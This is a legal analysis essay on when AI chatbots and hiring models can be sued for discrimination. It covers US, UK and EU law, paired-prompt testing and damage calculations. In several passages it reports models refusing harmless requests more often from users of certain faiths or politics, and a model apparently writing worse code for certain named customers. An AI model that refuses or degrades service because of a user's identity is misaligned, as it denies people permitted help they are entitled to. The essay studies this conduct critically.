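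Workday also said that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this position "odd" because it would expose a California company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

These rulings decide whom applicants can sue but leave open whether the software discriminated. Mobley has not claimed religious discrimination, but Title VII bans it in the same terms as race discrimination. The agency argument should therefore work just as well for an applicant a model marked down for mentioning a mosque. It would not help an applicant rejected for his politics unless a state or local law banned political discrimination in employment.

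In an early case about a housing chatbot, the Illinois fair housing nonprofit Open Communities sued the landlord Harbor Group Management and PERQ, the company that supplied its leasing chatbot, in 2023. It alleged that the chatbot turned away people who planned to pay with government housing vouchers. Illinois bans discrimination by source of income, and Open Communities also argued that the refusals fell disproportionately on Black renters. The parties settled in early 2024 through a consent decree, a court-approved agreement, so no judge decided whether PERQ was liable.

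The case is a useful practical precedent because the nonprofit named both the landlord and the software company, and because the alleged harm came from the chatbot's answers to enquiries, before anyone had applied. It did not involve religion or a difference in how the chatbot treated two users who sent the same message. If a leasing chatbot told a Muslim enquirer that a flat had gone and offered it to a Christian, the Fair Housing Act would clearly cover the landlord's conduct.

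In 2023, a court also refused to dismiss a housing discrimination case against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. SafeRent had argued that landlords made the final decisions. It later settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to "creditors", which include businesses that regularly take part in credit decisions. The Act plainly covers a bank that uses a model to reject borrowers, but it is less clear whether it covers the software company that supplies the model. A company that only licenses the model to the bank could argue that it takes no part in any credit decision. That would be harder to argue for a company that sets the cut-off score.

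### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

The deployer is usually the easier defendant because it deals with the customer or applicant, and a law on services or employment already applies to it. It gains little by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. That case concerned careless advice, not discrimination, but the airline's argument would be no stronger in a discrimination claim.

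A user can sue a developer directly over the developer's own public chatbot. If the developer only licenses a model to other companies, a claimant needs a legal theory that extends liability to the developer, and there are two main ones.

One is agency, as in *Mobley*. Workday sold a hiring product that allegedly rejected applicants. The developer of a general model would reply that nobody had delegated hiring to it and that it didn't know its model was reading job applications. This argument is strong if an employer wrote its own prompt asking the model to rank CVs. It weakens as the developer does more of the work, for example by selling a ready-made recruiting agent and running it for the employer.

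A developer could also be liable for helping someone else discriminate. California's damages provision applies to anyone who "denies, aids or incites a denial" of the rights in the Unruh Act, and D.C. law bans aiding and abetting discrimination. A developer that had seen test results showing that its model gave Muslim customers worse service, and kept supplying it to shops without warning them, would be more exposed to liability than one that didn't know.

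Contracts between the developer and the deployer determine which of them finally bears the cost. Either company may negotiate a promise that the other will reimburse it, but a customer can still sue whichever company the law makes liable.

A developer that publishes a model's weights is less directly involved in the harm, because it runs no service for the user, may not know who has downloaded the model, and cannot see or correct its answers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties and liability. The licence binds a software firm that downloads the model, but not that firm's customers. To hold the developer liable, those customers would still have to show that publishing the weights counted as providing them with a service or helping to deny them one.

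A claimant would also need a court with jurisdiction over a foreign publisher. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue a Canadian company in California because it had allegedly taken data from his phone while he was there. DeepSeek's app deals with American users similarly. Posting weights on a download site is a much weaker connection, and even a claimant who won would struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. A company that builds a product on R1's weights would therefore probably face any claim alone.

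### Organisations as claimants

Organisations can bring claims in D.C., because the D.C. Council defines a "person" to include corporations, associations and other organisations. This is relevant to CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek, in which the model wrote worse code when the prompt named certain customers. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Freedom Watch, an organisation, had standing (the right to bring a case at all) because it had lost audience and revenue, but it lost the case because of the "particular place" rule.

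In California, section 51.5 of the Civil Code forbids businesses from discriminating against or refusing to trade with a "person", a term that expressly includes companies and associations. The section also covers discrimination based on the protected traits of that person's members, employees, business associates or customers. A software firm could rely on it if a coding assistant gave the firm worse code because its client was a mosque. Few federal laws protect such a business as clearly.

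Section 1981, the 1866 law on racial discrimination in contracts, is stricter about who can sue. The Supreme Court held in *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006) that claimants must have, or be seeking, their own rights under the contract. If a Uyghur association hired a contractor who paid for the AI system, the contractor would hold the contract with the AI company, and the association might have no claim against the company.

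D.C.'s consumer protection law lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of a group of consumers if it has a sufficient connection with their interests. The Equal Rights Center sued Meta this way, without claiming that it had been shown the wrong advertisements itself, and the D.C. Superior Court accepted Black Facebook and Instagram users in the city as such a group. This matters for AI systems because a nonprofit can run paired-prompt tests that few individual users could.

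Claimants can also sue under consumer law. The court held that a breach of D.C.'s anti-discrimination law can be an unlawful trade practice. It also held that misleading statements about how a system works can be unlawful even if the company did not intend to deceive and no consumer was misled. If a company advertised that its chatbot served conservatives and liberals equally, and tests showed otherwise, a claimant could challenge the advertisement without proving that politics was a protected trait.

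Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, urges other states to use their consumer laws in this way, though he used to lead the legal team that developed the case. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission found in 1968 that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without saying that they would not rent to Black tenants. The argument is weaker against a company that has not promised equal treatment.

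### Contract terms and arbitration

An AI company's terms of service can make a claim harder to bring, but they can't simply cancel a right to equal treatment. Noah had also sued AOL for breaking its rules against harassment. The Virginia court dismissed that claim because the agreement let AOL enforce the rules "in its sole discretion" and said the rules gave members no rights. An AI company's published fairness rules may be just as hard for users to enforce under contract law. Noah's Title II claim failed for other reasons, and the judge did not suggest that he had waived it by agreeing to AOL's terms.

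Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, often with a waiver that bars users from joining a class action. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have contained both. The Supreme Court has generally required courts to enforce such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), including for claims under discrimination statutes. A user who was refused a recipe is unlikely to sue alone, so a class waiver can in practice end a claim before anyone decides whether the company broke the law.

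Some claimants can avoid these clauses. The lawyer who left Square's website never agreed to its terms, and a job applicant screened by an employer's model may never have agreed to the developer's. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that arbitration clauses don't bind public agencies that did not sign them. California courts refuse to enforce a term that stops a consumer from seeking, in any forum, an injunction that would protect the general public.

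### Remedies under each law

A claimant who wins under Title II gets an injunction (an order to stop discriminating) and usually legal fees, but no damages. Former customers may not be able to get even an injunction. The plaintiff in *Noah* might not have had standing to seek one, because he had cancelled his account. Breaking the Unruh Act costs a company far more, because a court can award up to three times the claimant's actual loss, and at least $4,000 for each offence even if the loss was tiny.

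| Law | What a claimant can win | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Title II | Injunction and fees, no damages | Justice Department, for a pattern or practice |
| Unruh Act | Up to triple damages, at least $4,000 per offence, injunction and fees | State attorney general and local prosecutors |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Damages, injunction and fees | D.C. attorney general |
| D.C. consumer protection law | Triple damages or $1,500 per violation, whichever is greater, plus fees | D.C. attorney general |
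| Section 1981 | Damages with no statutory cap, and fees | None specific to the statute |
| Title VII | Back pay, injunction, fees, and other damages capped at $50,000 to $300,000 by size of employer | EEOC, against private employers |
| Fair Housing Act | Actual and punitive damages, injunction and fees | HUD and the Justice Department |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Actual damages, fees, and limited punitive damages | Federal financial regulators and the Justice Department |

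The D.C. Council's *Attorney General Civil Rights Enforcement Clarification Amendment Act of 2022* gave the city's attorney general express authority to enforce the D.C. Human Rights Act. Public enforcement matters most where individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Federal enforcement has been limited. The EEOC supported Mobley's argument in court, but according to Seyfarth Shaw, it had not brought its own case over an employer's use of AI even before President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact.

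In France, a company convicted of discrimination can be fined up to €225,000, five times the maximum for an individual. Under the EU's GDPR, a company that unlawfully processes data about users' beliefs can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A British court can compensate a customer who was refused service for injured feelings as well as financial loss, but the Equality Act sets no minimum sum, unlike California's law.

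### What $4,000 per offence could add up to

Suppose 100,000 Californians tell a chatbot that they are Muslim, and each then sends one lawful request. The model refuses 5% of them, but would have refused only 2% if they had not mentioned their religion. These figures are invented, since no published test supplies real ones. The minimum award for the extra refusals would be:

A = N × k × (r₁ − r₀) × $4,000

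N is the number of users, k is the number of requests each sends, r₁ is the refusal rate with the identity signal and r₀ is the rate without it. In this example, A = 100,000 × 1 × (0.05 − 0.02) × $4,000 = $12 million. The same 3,000 extra refusals would come to $4.5 million at D.C.'s $1,500 minimum and to nothing under Title II.

The California figure assumes that the users prove intentional discrimination, no defence applies, each extra refusal counts as one offence, and a class action can go ahead. If each user sent ten such requests and a court counted each extra refusal as a separate offence, the total would be $120 million. If the company's terms validly barred class actions, each user would have to claim $4,000 individually.

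It would also be hard to identify whom to pay. The model refused 5,000 people, and 2,000 of them would have been refused anyway, but the company couldn't tell from its records which ones. Paying all 5,000 would cost $20 million and compensate 2,000 people whose religion made no difference.

A judge might also reduce a very large total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated marketing calls, a jury's findings led to an award of $925 million, at $500 a call. A federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was so out of proportion to the offence that it violated the company's constitutional right to due process.

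## Proving that a user was treated worse because of belief

Under the Unruh Act, a user must usually prove that the company discriminated intentionally, and other disparate treatment claims also depend on why the user was refused. If a waiter turns a customer away, a lawyer can question the waiter under oath. Asking a model why it refused is much less useful, because it will write a plausible explanation whether or not the explanation is true. Claimants therefore depend on experiments and the company's documents.

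### The but-for question and the paired-prompt test

Many American laws require a claimant to show that belief was a but-for cause of the worse treatment. The standard account of this test is in the US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a Title VII case about employers that had fired workers for being gay or transgender. The test changes one fact, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the outcome changes. A judge can only imagine what a human manager would have done if that fact had been different, but a tester can run a model on both versions, and a paired-prompt test does this many times.

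An outcome can have several but-for causes. Suppose a model answers questions about fertiliser and answers people who mention a mosque, but refuses when a message contains both. Each mention is a but-for cause of the refusal. Under *Bostock*, an employer can't avoid liability just by citing another contributing factor, so citing the mention of fertiliser would not be a defence.

The same standard applies to section 1981. In *Comcast Corporation v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned television company sued after Comcast declined to carry its channels. A lower court had let the case proceed because race might have played some role in the decision. The Supreme Court held that the company had to show that it would have kept its rights if its owner had not been Black. A Jewish customer who sued an AI company under section 1981 would have to meet this standard.

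Ordinary claimants often have nothing to compare their treatment with. In 2021 the equal opportunities commission in Madison, Wisconsin, rejected a complaint against a tavern from a woman who had been posting pro-police signs nearby. The commission found too little evidence that the tavern had treated her differently because of the signs, according to Volokh, and nobody could repeat her visit without them to check.

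A test for unequal treatment based on belief should compare users who are otherwise alike. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a questionnaire about stigma in the role of 627 different people. The refusal rate was 42.6% for very religious people, 7.8% for the somewhat religious and 24.0% for those who were not religious. These gaps alone don't show that religion caused the refusals, because the people also differed in age, race and education. The refusal rate for those aged 15 to 18 was 60.0%, so if the very religious group was also younger, age could explain part of the gap. A defendant's expert would raise this objection.

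Haq and Saldías found 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and refused for others, including the sentence opening "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". Since the content was the same each time, they reasonably consider the stated identity the most likely trigger. But most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time even if nothing has changed. A tester has to send the prompt repeatedly with each identity to separate the effect of identity from this randomness.

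### Looser tests of causation

Some laws require less than but-for causation. Title VII lets an employee win by proving that religion was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer then shows that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award damages, though it can still declare that the employer broke the law.

Washington, D.C., forbids acts done "wholly or partially" for a discriminatory reason. That wording could help a user whose request the model might well have refused anyway. Suppose a model refuses a certain request from 70% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans. A Republican who was refused would struggle to show that the model would have answered if not for his party, but in D.C. he could argue that his party was part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes labeled Falun Gong a sensitive group in its written reasoning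 before refusing. That reasoning would be useful evidence for a similar argument about religion.

The D.C. text on FindLaw also has a clause on "subterfuge", which covers reasons a business would not have given but for discrimination. Suppose a chatbot cites its weapons policy when a Muslim asks about fertiliser, but never when a Christian asks the same question. The policy may be sensible, but the company would be applying it because of the user's faith.

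### What 1,000 matched prompts can prove

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests, each in two versions that differ only in whether the user belongs to faith A or faith B. In 60 pairs the model refuses only the user of faith A, and in 20 it refuses only the user of faith B. It treats both users alike in the other 920. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the pairs that differ:

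χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model refused only faith A, and c is the number in which it refused only faith B. If faith made no difference, each of the 80 pairs would be equally likely to count toward b or c. A statistic of 20 or more would then occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

So the model refuses users of faith A more often on requests like these, and chance is not a credible explanation. The stated faith caused the gap, because nothing else differed between the two versions. The gap is fairly small, at 40 extra refusals in 1,000 requests, or four percentage points. The statistic measures how confident the tester can be that a difference exists, not how large the difference is. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, the statistic would be 200, but the gap would still be four points.

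The result does not show why the model reacts to faith, or whether anyone at the company intended it to. It applies only to the model version, system prompt and requests tested, and the company may have changed the model or the system prompt since the model refused the claimant's request. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, so fifty rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than fifty different questions.

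A statistic of zero would not clear the company either. If 40 pairs favoured the Muslim user and 40 favoured the Christian, the test would find no overall difference, but the model might be refusing Muslims who ask about chemistry and Christians who ask about medicine. Title VII protects individuals, and *Bostock* rejects the defence that an employer treats groups equally overall. It relies partly on a 1978 case in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The rule was unlawful even though it treated men and women equally as groups. A tester can look for differences that cancel out by repeating each pair many times and examining each topic separately.

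### From a pattern to one refused user

Even solid proof that a model refuses conservatives more often does not prove that it refused one particular conservative because of his politics. It would have refused some of them anyway. The excess fraction estimates how many refusals the identity signal accounts for:

E = 1 − r₀ / r₁

E is (r₁ − r₀)/r₁, where r₁ is the refusal rate with the signal and r₀ is the rate without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured refusal rates of 25.5% for conservatives and 16.2% for liberals, so E is about 36%. Of every 100 conservatives whom Haiku refused, about 36 would have got an answer if they had been liberals. For Llama 4 Scout, the rates were 13.5% and 3.1%, so E is about 77%.

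In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that his account is more than 50% likely to be true. On these figures alone, a conservative refused by Scout would succeed and one refused by Haiku would fail, even though the gaps are similar (10.4 and 9.3 percentage points).

Whether a claimant was treated worse also depends on whom they are compared with. In the same experiment, Haiku refused politically neutral users 11.9% of the time, and Scout refused them 7.0% of the time.

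| Model | Excess fraction, compared with liberals | Excess fraction, compared with neutral users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 48% |

When the comparison is with neutral users, the Haiku claimant passes 50% and the Scout claimant falls just short. A court would have to decide whether to ask how the system would have treated the user if he had held the opposite politics or if he had been neutral.

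The formula assumes that the signal never prevents a refusal. That was false in the example with faiths A and B, where in 20 pairs the model refused only the user of faith B. Suppose that it refused both users in another 100 pairs. It then refused users of faith A 160 times and users of faith B 120 times, so the excess fraction E is 25%. But in 60 of the 160 refusals of faith A users, or 37.5%, the matching user of faith B got an answer. When a signal causes some refusals and prevents others, E gives only the minimum share of refusals that it caused.

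The formula also assumes that the claimant resembles the users in the test. Haiku refused questions about abortion far more often than questions about Gaza, so its average is weak evidence of how it treated a claimant who asked about either.

This calculation illustrates the problem and is not a legal rule. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts have wanted evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of illness, which corresponds to an excess fraction above 50%. No court appears to have adopted that threshold for refusals by AI systems.

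A claimant could avoid most of these assumptions by testing his own conversation. If the company has kept the model version, the system prompt and the stored memories, an expert could rerun the request a thousand times unchanged and a thousand times without the identity signal. Refusal rates of 90% and 5% would give an excess fraction of 94%, which would apply to his request rather than an average user's. He would probably need a court order to get this material from the company.

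Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a Title VII case about a trucking company, the Supreme Court held that once the government had proved that discrimination was the company's standard practice, the company had to show that it had rejected each individual for a lawful reason. A four-point gap that nobody had noticed would be hard to describe as standard practice.

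In EU law, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) notes that the Court of Justice has allowed national courts to take account of an employer's failure to explain whom it hired. A court might draw a similar inference from an AI company's refusal to release its logs.

### Whether a company intends what its model learned

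Disparate treatment in American law must also be intentional. This requirement is hard to apply to trained models because often nobody at the company decided to refuse the user or knew that the model would. No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a difference in treatment that a model learned by accident can count as intentional.

A company's choice to let a model deal with customers may make it responsible for the model's answers, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's. A claimant could argue that the same choice means the company intends whatever the model does, but being responsible for an act is different from intending it. When a prejudiced employee turns someone away, the law attributes the employee's intention to the employer, but courts have not recognised a model as having intentions that they could attribute to a company.

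A better argument comes from *Bostock*, where the court said that an employer that intentionally sets a rule making hiring depend on sex breaks the law even if it never learns an applicant's sex. A trained model works somewhat like such a rule. If a deployer's system prompt told the model to be wary of Muslims, someone set the rule intentionally. If training examples meant to stop hate speech led the model to treat Muslims differently, the company intended the training but not the resulting rule.

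The California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) supports the argument that using a trait as an input is itself intentional discrimination. The Unruh Act requires "willful, affirmative misconduct", and Facebook argued that its advertising tools were neutral and at most had unequal effects. The court disagreed because the complaint alleged that Facebook made every user state their age and gender, and that its tools expressly relied on both to decide who would see an advertisement. The court also held that pursuing profit was no excuse and that evidence of unequal effects could help to prove intent. It was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it assumed the allegations were true.

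A chatbot whose memory or customer records list a user's religion is the closest match to Facebook's tools, because the company built a system that stores the trait and supplies it to the model. The argument is weaker if the user mentions a mosque in passing, because the company did not ask for that information and the model has to process the whole message to answer it. Many users also want the model to consider their religion, such as when they ask for a kosher recipe. A claimant would therefore need to show that the trait led to worse service, not just that the model had access to it.

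Evidence that the company knew about the difference would help, but knowledge is not intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a legislature intends to discriminate if it acts because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A developer that knew its model refused conservatives more often, but released it to meet a deadline, would argue that it acted in spite of the difference.

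That defence is less convincing if the company fixed similar problems for other people. *Counterfactual fairness* examines an Italian court case about an algorithm that ranked food delivery riders and marked them down for missing shifts. The company had exempted absences caused by accidents at work or platform failures. The court concluded that ignoring other reasons for absence was a deliberate design choice, not a technical limitation. Similarly, a developer that removed a gap affecting liberals but left an equally large one affecting conservatives would find it hard to call the remaining gap an accident.

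Knowledge also matters when one company is accused of helping another to discriminate, because *Liapes* requires the helper to know about the discrimination and give substantial assistance. A court dismissed such a claim in *Shah v. Woodbury*, as described in *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. The claimant said that an advertiser had helped Facebook to discriminate, but he also alleged in his complaint that Facebook's algorithm would have discriminated whatever audience the advertiser chose. A shop that used a developer's chatbot with its default settings could make the same argument if a customer accused it of helping the developer, though it would still be answerable for the service it gave its own customers.

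Companies can reply that they did not intend any difference in treatment. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) made this argument in a letter criticising the *Liapes* decision. It said that with so many users, advertisers and automated auctions, some incidental correlations between advertisements and protected traits are probably inevitable, and that punishing them would come close to liability without fault. This objection is strong against a claim that rests only on different groups getting different results, but weaker against a paired-prompt test, in which the two users are identical apart from their stated belief. Such a test can prove that the stated belief caused the difference, but not that the developer intended it. A developer that had tested its model carefully for such differences and found none would have a good answer to a disparate treatment claim in the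 United States.

The D.C. lawsuit over Meta's college advertisements may be the first to explore the issue in detail. In Brody's reading, the D.C. Superior Court accepted in 2025 that the nonprofit had properly alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The court let the whole case proceed, but it mostly discussed unequal effects. It said little about intent beyond the allegation that Meta knowingly used the algorithm.

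### Direct discrimination without intent

In Britain and the EU, claimants do not have to prove intent, so the same test results would do much more to prove their case. In the *JFS* case (2009), a Jewish school in London gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, which usually depended on the mother's descent. The school was sincerely applying religious law, but a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that it had directly discriminated by ethnic origin. Kelly-Lyth cites the same case for the principle that unconscious bias can amount to direct discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) says that direct discrimination in EU law requires no moral wrongdoing, and so covers more cases than disparate treatment.

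Under British law, a claimant must show that a protected trait was the reason for less favourable treatment. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) points out that there is no general ban on knowing or considering such a trait. A chatbot can therefore use a Muslim's religion to suggest prayer times.

Scholars used to discuss biased algorithms mainly as indirect discrimination, but *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) argued that some biases in common systems are direct discrimination. As Binns (2024) explains in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, a company can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination. For example, a developer that had directly discriminated against Muslims could not excuse it by showing that its safety training was otherwise valuable.

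Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a narrower definition, under which direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's trait as a reason to do so. A developer that had never considered how its model treated Muslims would not meet this definition, and it is doubtful whether a model regards anything as a reason in the relevant sense. Most differences in treatment that models learn by accident could then only be indirect discrimination. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the swimming pool case, in which the council lost because of the rule it applied, regardless of what it thought about men.

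### Refusing a person or refusing a message

A company can accept that a user's words triggered a refusal and still argue that it objected to the request, not the person. The fullest British discussion of this distinction is in *Ashers*. The UK Supreme Court started from the principle that treating everyone exactly the same way can't be direct discrimination. A lower court had ruled for the customer because the cake was associated with gay and bisexual people. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, noting that the bakery employed and served gay people and that the slogan could also benefit the parents, children and friends of gay and bisexual people. It compared the order to asking a Christian printer to print atheist leaflets.

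The court also held that the law protects the customer's beliefs, not those of the business. The bakery's owners had acted on their own religion, but that did not make the refusal religious discrimination against Lee. Similarly, a conservative in Northern Ireland could not win by showing that a developer's left-wing staff had influenced a refusal, if liberals who sent the same request were also refused.

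Two sets of complaints in Colorado required officials to distinguish between refusing a customer and refusing a message. In 2012 the baker Jack Phillips refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, who had not asked for any particular message. The state's civil rights commission decided that he had discriminated based on sexual orientation. In 2014 a Christian customer, William Jack, asked three other bakeries for cakes with messages condemning homosexuality. They refused, and he complained of religious discrimination. State officials rejected his complaints because the bakeries had objected to the messages and were willing to serve Christians.

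In *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker, Phillips, because the commission had been hostile to his religion. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, four of the nine justices accepted a distinction between bakers who would have refused a message from anyone and a baker who refused a cake because a gay couple wanted it. Justices Gorsuch and Alito would have treated cakes with and without words the same way. Phillips said he would have refused to make a cake for a gay wedding no matter who ordered it. Whether he refused a person or a message therefore depends on whether the order is described as "a wedding cake" or "a cake for a gay wedding".

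The same problem arises with chatbots. Suppose a model refuses to write a cover letter for a woman who mentions that she is Muslim, but writes it when she leaves out her faith. People of every faith want cover letters, so the model refused because of her religion, not because of what she asked for. Her claim would be strong wherever the law covered the service and did not require intent.

Suppose a Catholic asks a model for a leaflet arguing that gay marriage is sinful, and the model refuses. If it also refuses an atheist who sends the same request, the company can rely on *Ashers* and the decisions about the three Colorado bakeries. If it writes the leaflet for the atheist, it has treated the Catholic worse because of his faith. A single refusal is consistent with both, so a paired-prompt test could decide the case.

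A third user wants to ask his employer for time off for Eid, a Muslim festival. The model has learned to avoid Islamic subjects and refuses to write the letter for anyone. A test that varied the user's faith would find no difference, but one that varied the festival might find that the model writes the same letter for Good Friday. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* used a design similar to the second test. A difference between festivals would show that the model treats Islamic content worse, but the claimant would still have to connect that content with Muslim users.

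### Proxies for belief

A claimant can try to make that connection by arguing that the content is a proxy for the belief. British courts treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if the proxy matches the protected characteristic exactly. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of *Preddy v Bull* (2013), in which hotel owners let double rooms only to married couples and turned away a couple in a civil partnership. Only opposite-sex couples could marry at the time, so the rule excluded every same-sex couple. Wanting an Eid letter does not match being Muslim so exactly, because a colleague or a personnel officer of another faith might want one. In Britain the third user would probably have to claim indirect discrimination.

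American courts can be more flexible. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Supreme Court said that courts can readily presume hostility to a group when someone irrationally targets an activity practiced mostly by that group. Its example was a tax on wearing yarmulkes, which it called a tax on Jews. A developer would reply that its model was less helpful because of an accident of safety training, not hostility.

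Binns separates two questions about proxies in algorithms. "Proxy capacity" is whether a feature is linked closely enough to the protected trait, and "proxy use" is whether the system relies on that feature. Suppose a model gives worse answers to people who write "inshallah", an Arabic phrase meaning "God willing". A tester can establish use by deleting the phrase and comparing the answers. Capacity depends on how closely the phrase is linked to being Muslim, and many Arab Christians also use it.

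A model can also combine a name, a neighbourhood and a remark about fasting to infer a user's religion much more accurately than it could from any one of them. If it then treats the user worse, he may not need to argue that these details are proxies for religion, because many laws also protect people from discrimination over a religion they only appear to have.

Companies sometimes say that they reacted to a risk and not to a belief. Volokh describes a decision by Seattle's civil rights office that let a restaurant turn away a known member of Patriot Prayer, a political group whose events had sometimes involved violence, because the restaurant feared a fight with other diners. A chatbot's users don't share a physical space, so its developer can't cite that risk. The developer might argue that members of such a group are more likely to misuse its model, but that would hardly explain refusing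 a harmless request, such as one for a recipe. The argument would also be risky in California, where the state supreme court held in *Marina Point* that a business can't exclude people solely because it expects others like them to misbehave.

### Whether political tailoring counts as worse treatment

A user who is refused an answer is clearly worse off than one who gets it. It is less clear that anyone is worse off when a model shifts its political stance to suit each user. The Northern Irish law applies when a business treats someone "less favourably", while the Unruh Act and the D.C. law require "full and equal" service. *Bostock* quotes a dictionary that defines "discriminate" as to "make a difference in treatment or favor", which could cover any difference. But in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court said that an employee suing under Title VII over a job transfer must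 show some harm, though it need not be serious.

Harm is easy to identify when a question has a right answer. If a model gives a conservative a less accurate account of the unemployment figures because it predicts he will prefer that version, he has received worse service even if he likes the answer. But accuracy can't show whether a user was treated worse on a question like whether abortion should be legal.

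A claimant could argue that sorting people by their traits is harmful in itself. The nonprofit suing Meta alleged that Meta had stigmatised Black users by treating them as less suited to good colleges, and the claimant in *Liapes* complained of both stereotyped treatment and missed advertisements. Both could also point to a loss, such as information about a college or an insurance policy. Brody describes the case against Meta as about "different quality service for the same price", but a user whose chatbot agreed with him about abortion would struggle to explain how his service was worse.

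He would have a better case if he had asked for an impartial answer. Suppose the model gave him a one-sided argument for the conservative view, but gave a balanced account to a user who asked the same question without mentioning politics. He could then show that the other user received a service he had requested but did not get.

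## When an unequal effect is enough

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write letters about Eid for any user. A Muslim user would have a weak claim of direct discrimination, because the chatbot treats every user alike. A claim of disparate impact would suit him better, because it concerns a rule's effect on different groups, and he would not have to prove why anyone adopted it.

### The steps of a claim

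The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones and had no significant link to doing the jobs well. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

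Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to the theory, sets out how a claim now proceeds:

1. The claimant names a particular practice, which may be neutral on its face.
2. She shows that the practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
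3. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
4. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

Suppose an employer's AI hiring assistant rejects everyone who can't work on Saturdays. The rule doesn't mention religion, but it excludes observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists far more often than other applicants. The employer would argue that it needs staff for its weekend trade, and an applicant might reply that staff could swap shifts at no cost. If she won, the court could award her back pay and order the employer to hire her, but Title VII does not allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact.

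Title VII also requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing chain had turned down an applicant whose headscarf broke its ban on caps. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not reject an applicant in order to avoid accommodating her religious practice. Because this rule depends on the employer's motive, it might not help an applicant whom software rejected for wanting Saturdays off before anyone knew her reason was religious. A disparate impact claim would not require proof of motive.

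The first step can be difficult when a model makes the decision. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to let cannery workers rely on overall statistics about who held which jobs, and required them to isolate the practice responsible. A tendency spread across billions of weights is harder to isolate than a keyword filter or a line in a system prompt. Under the 1991 amendments, however, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A neural network seems a good candidate for that treatment.

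### Neutral rules that could burden believers or partisans

Suppose a developer worried about animal cruelty trains its model to refuse all questions about slaughtering animals without stunning them first. Most of the people who ask will be Muslims or Jews, because halal and kosher rules govern how animals are slaughtered. Under a less burdensome rule, the model would refuse only requests that suggested cruelty or a breach of the law.

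A filter can burden one political side because of the words that side uses. If abusive posts in the training data often contain "illegal immigrants" and rarely "undocumented migrants", the filter may learn to block the first phrase wherever it appears. Conservatives use that phrase more, so the filter would block more of their harmless messages. In most places they would have no claim, because the law does not prohibit discrimination based on political belief. A filter that blocked common anti-abortion phrases would be riskier for a company, because it would also burden Catholics and evangelicals.

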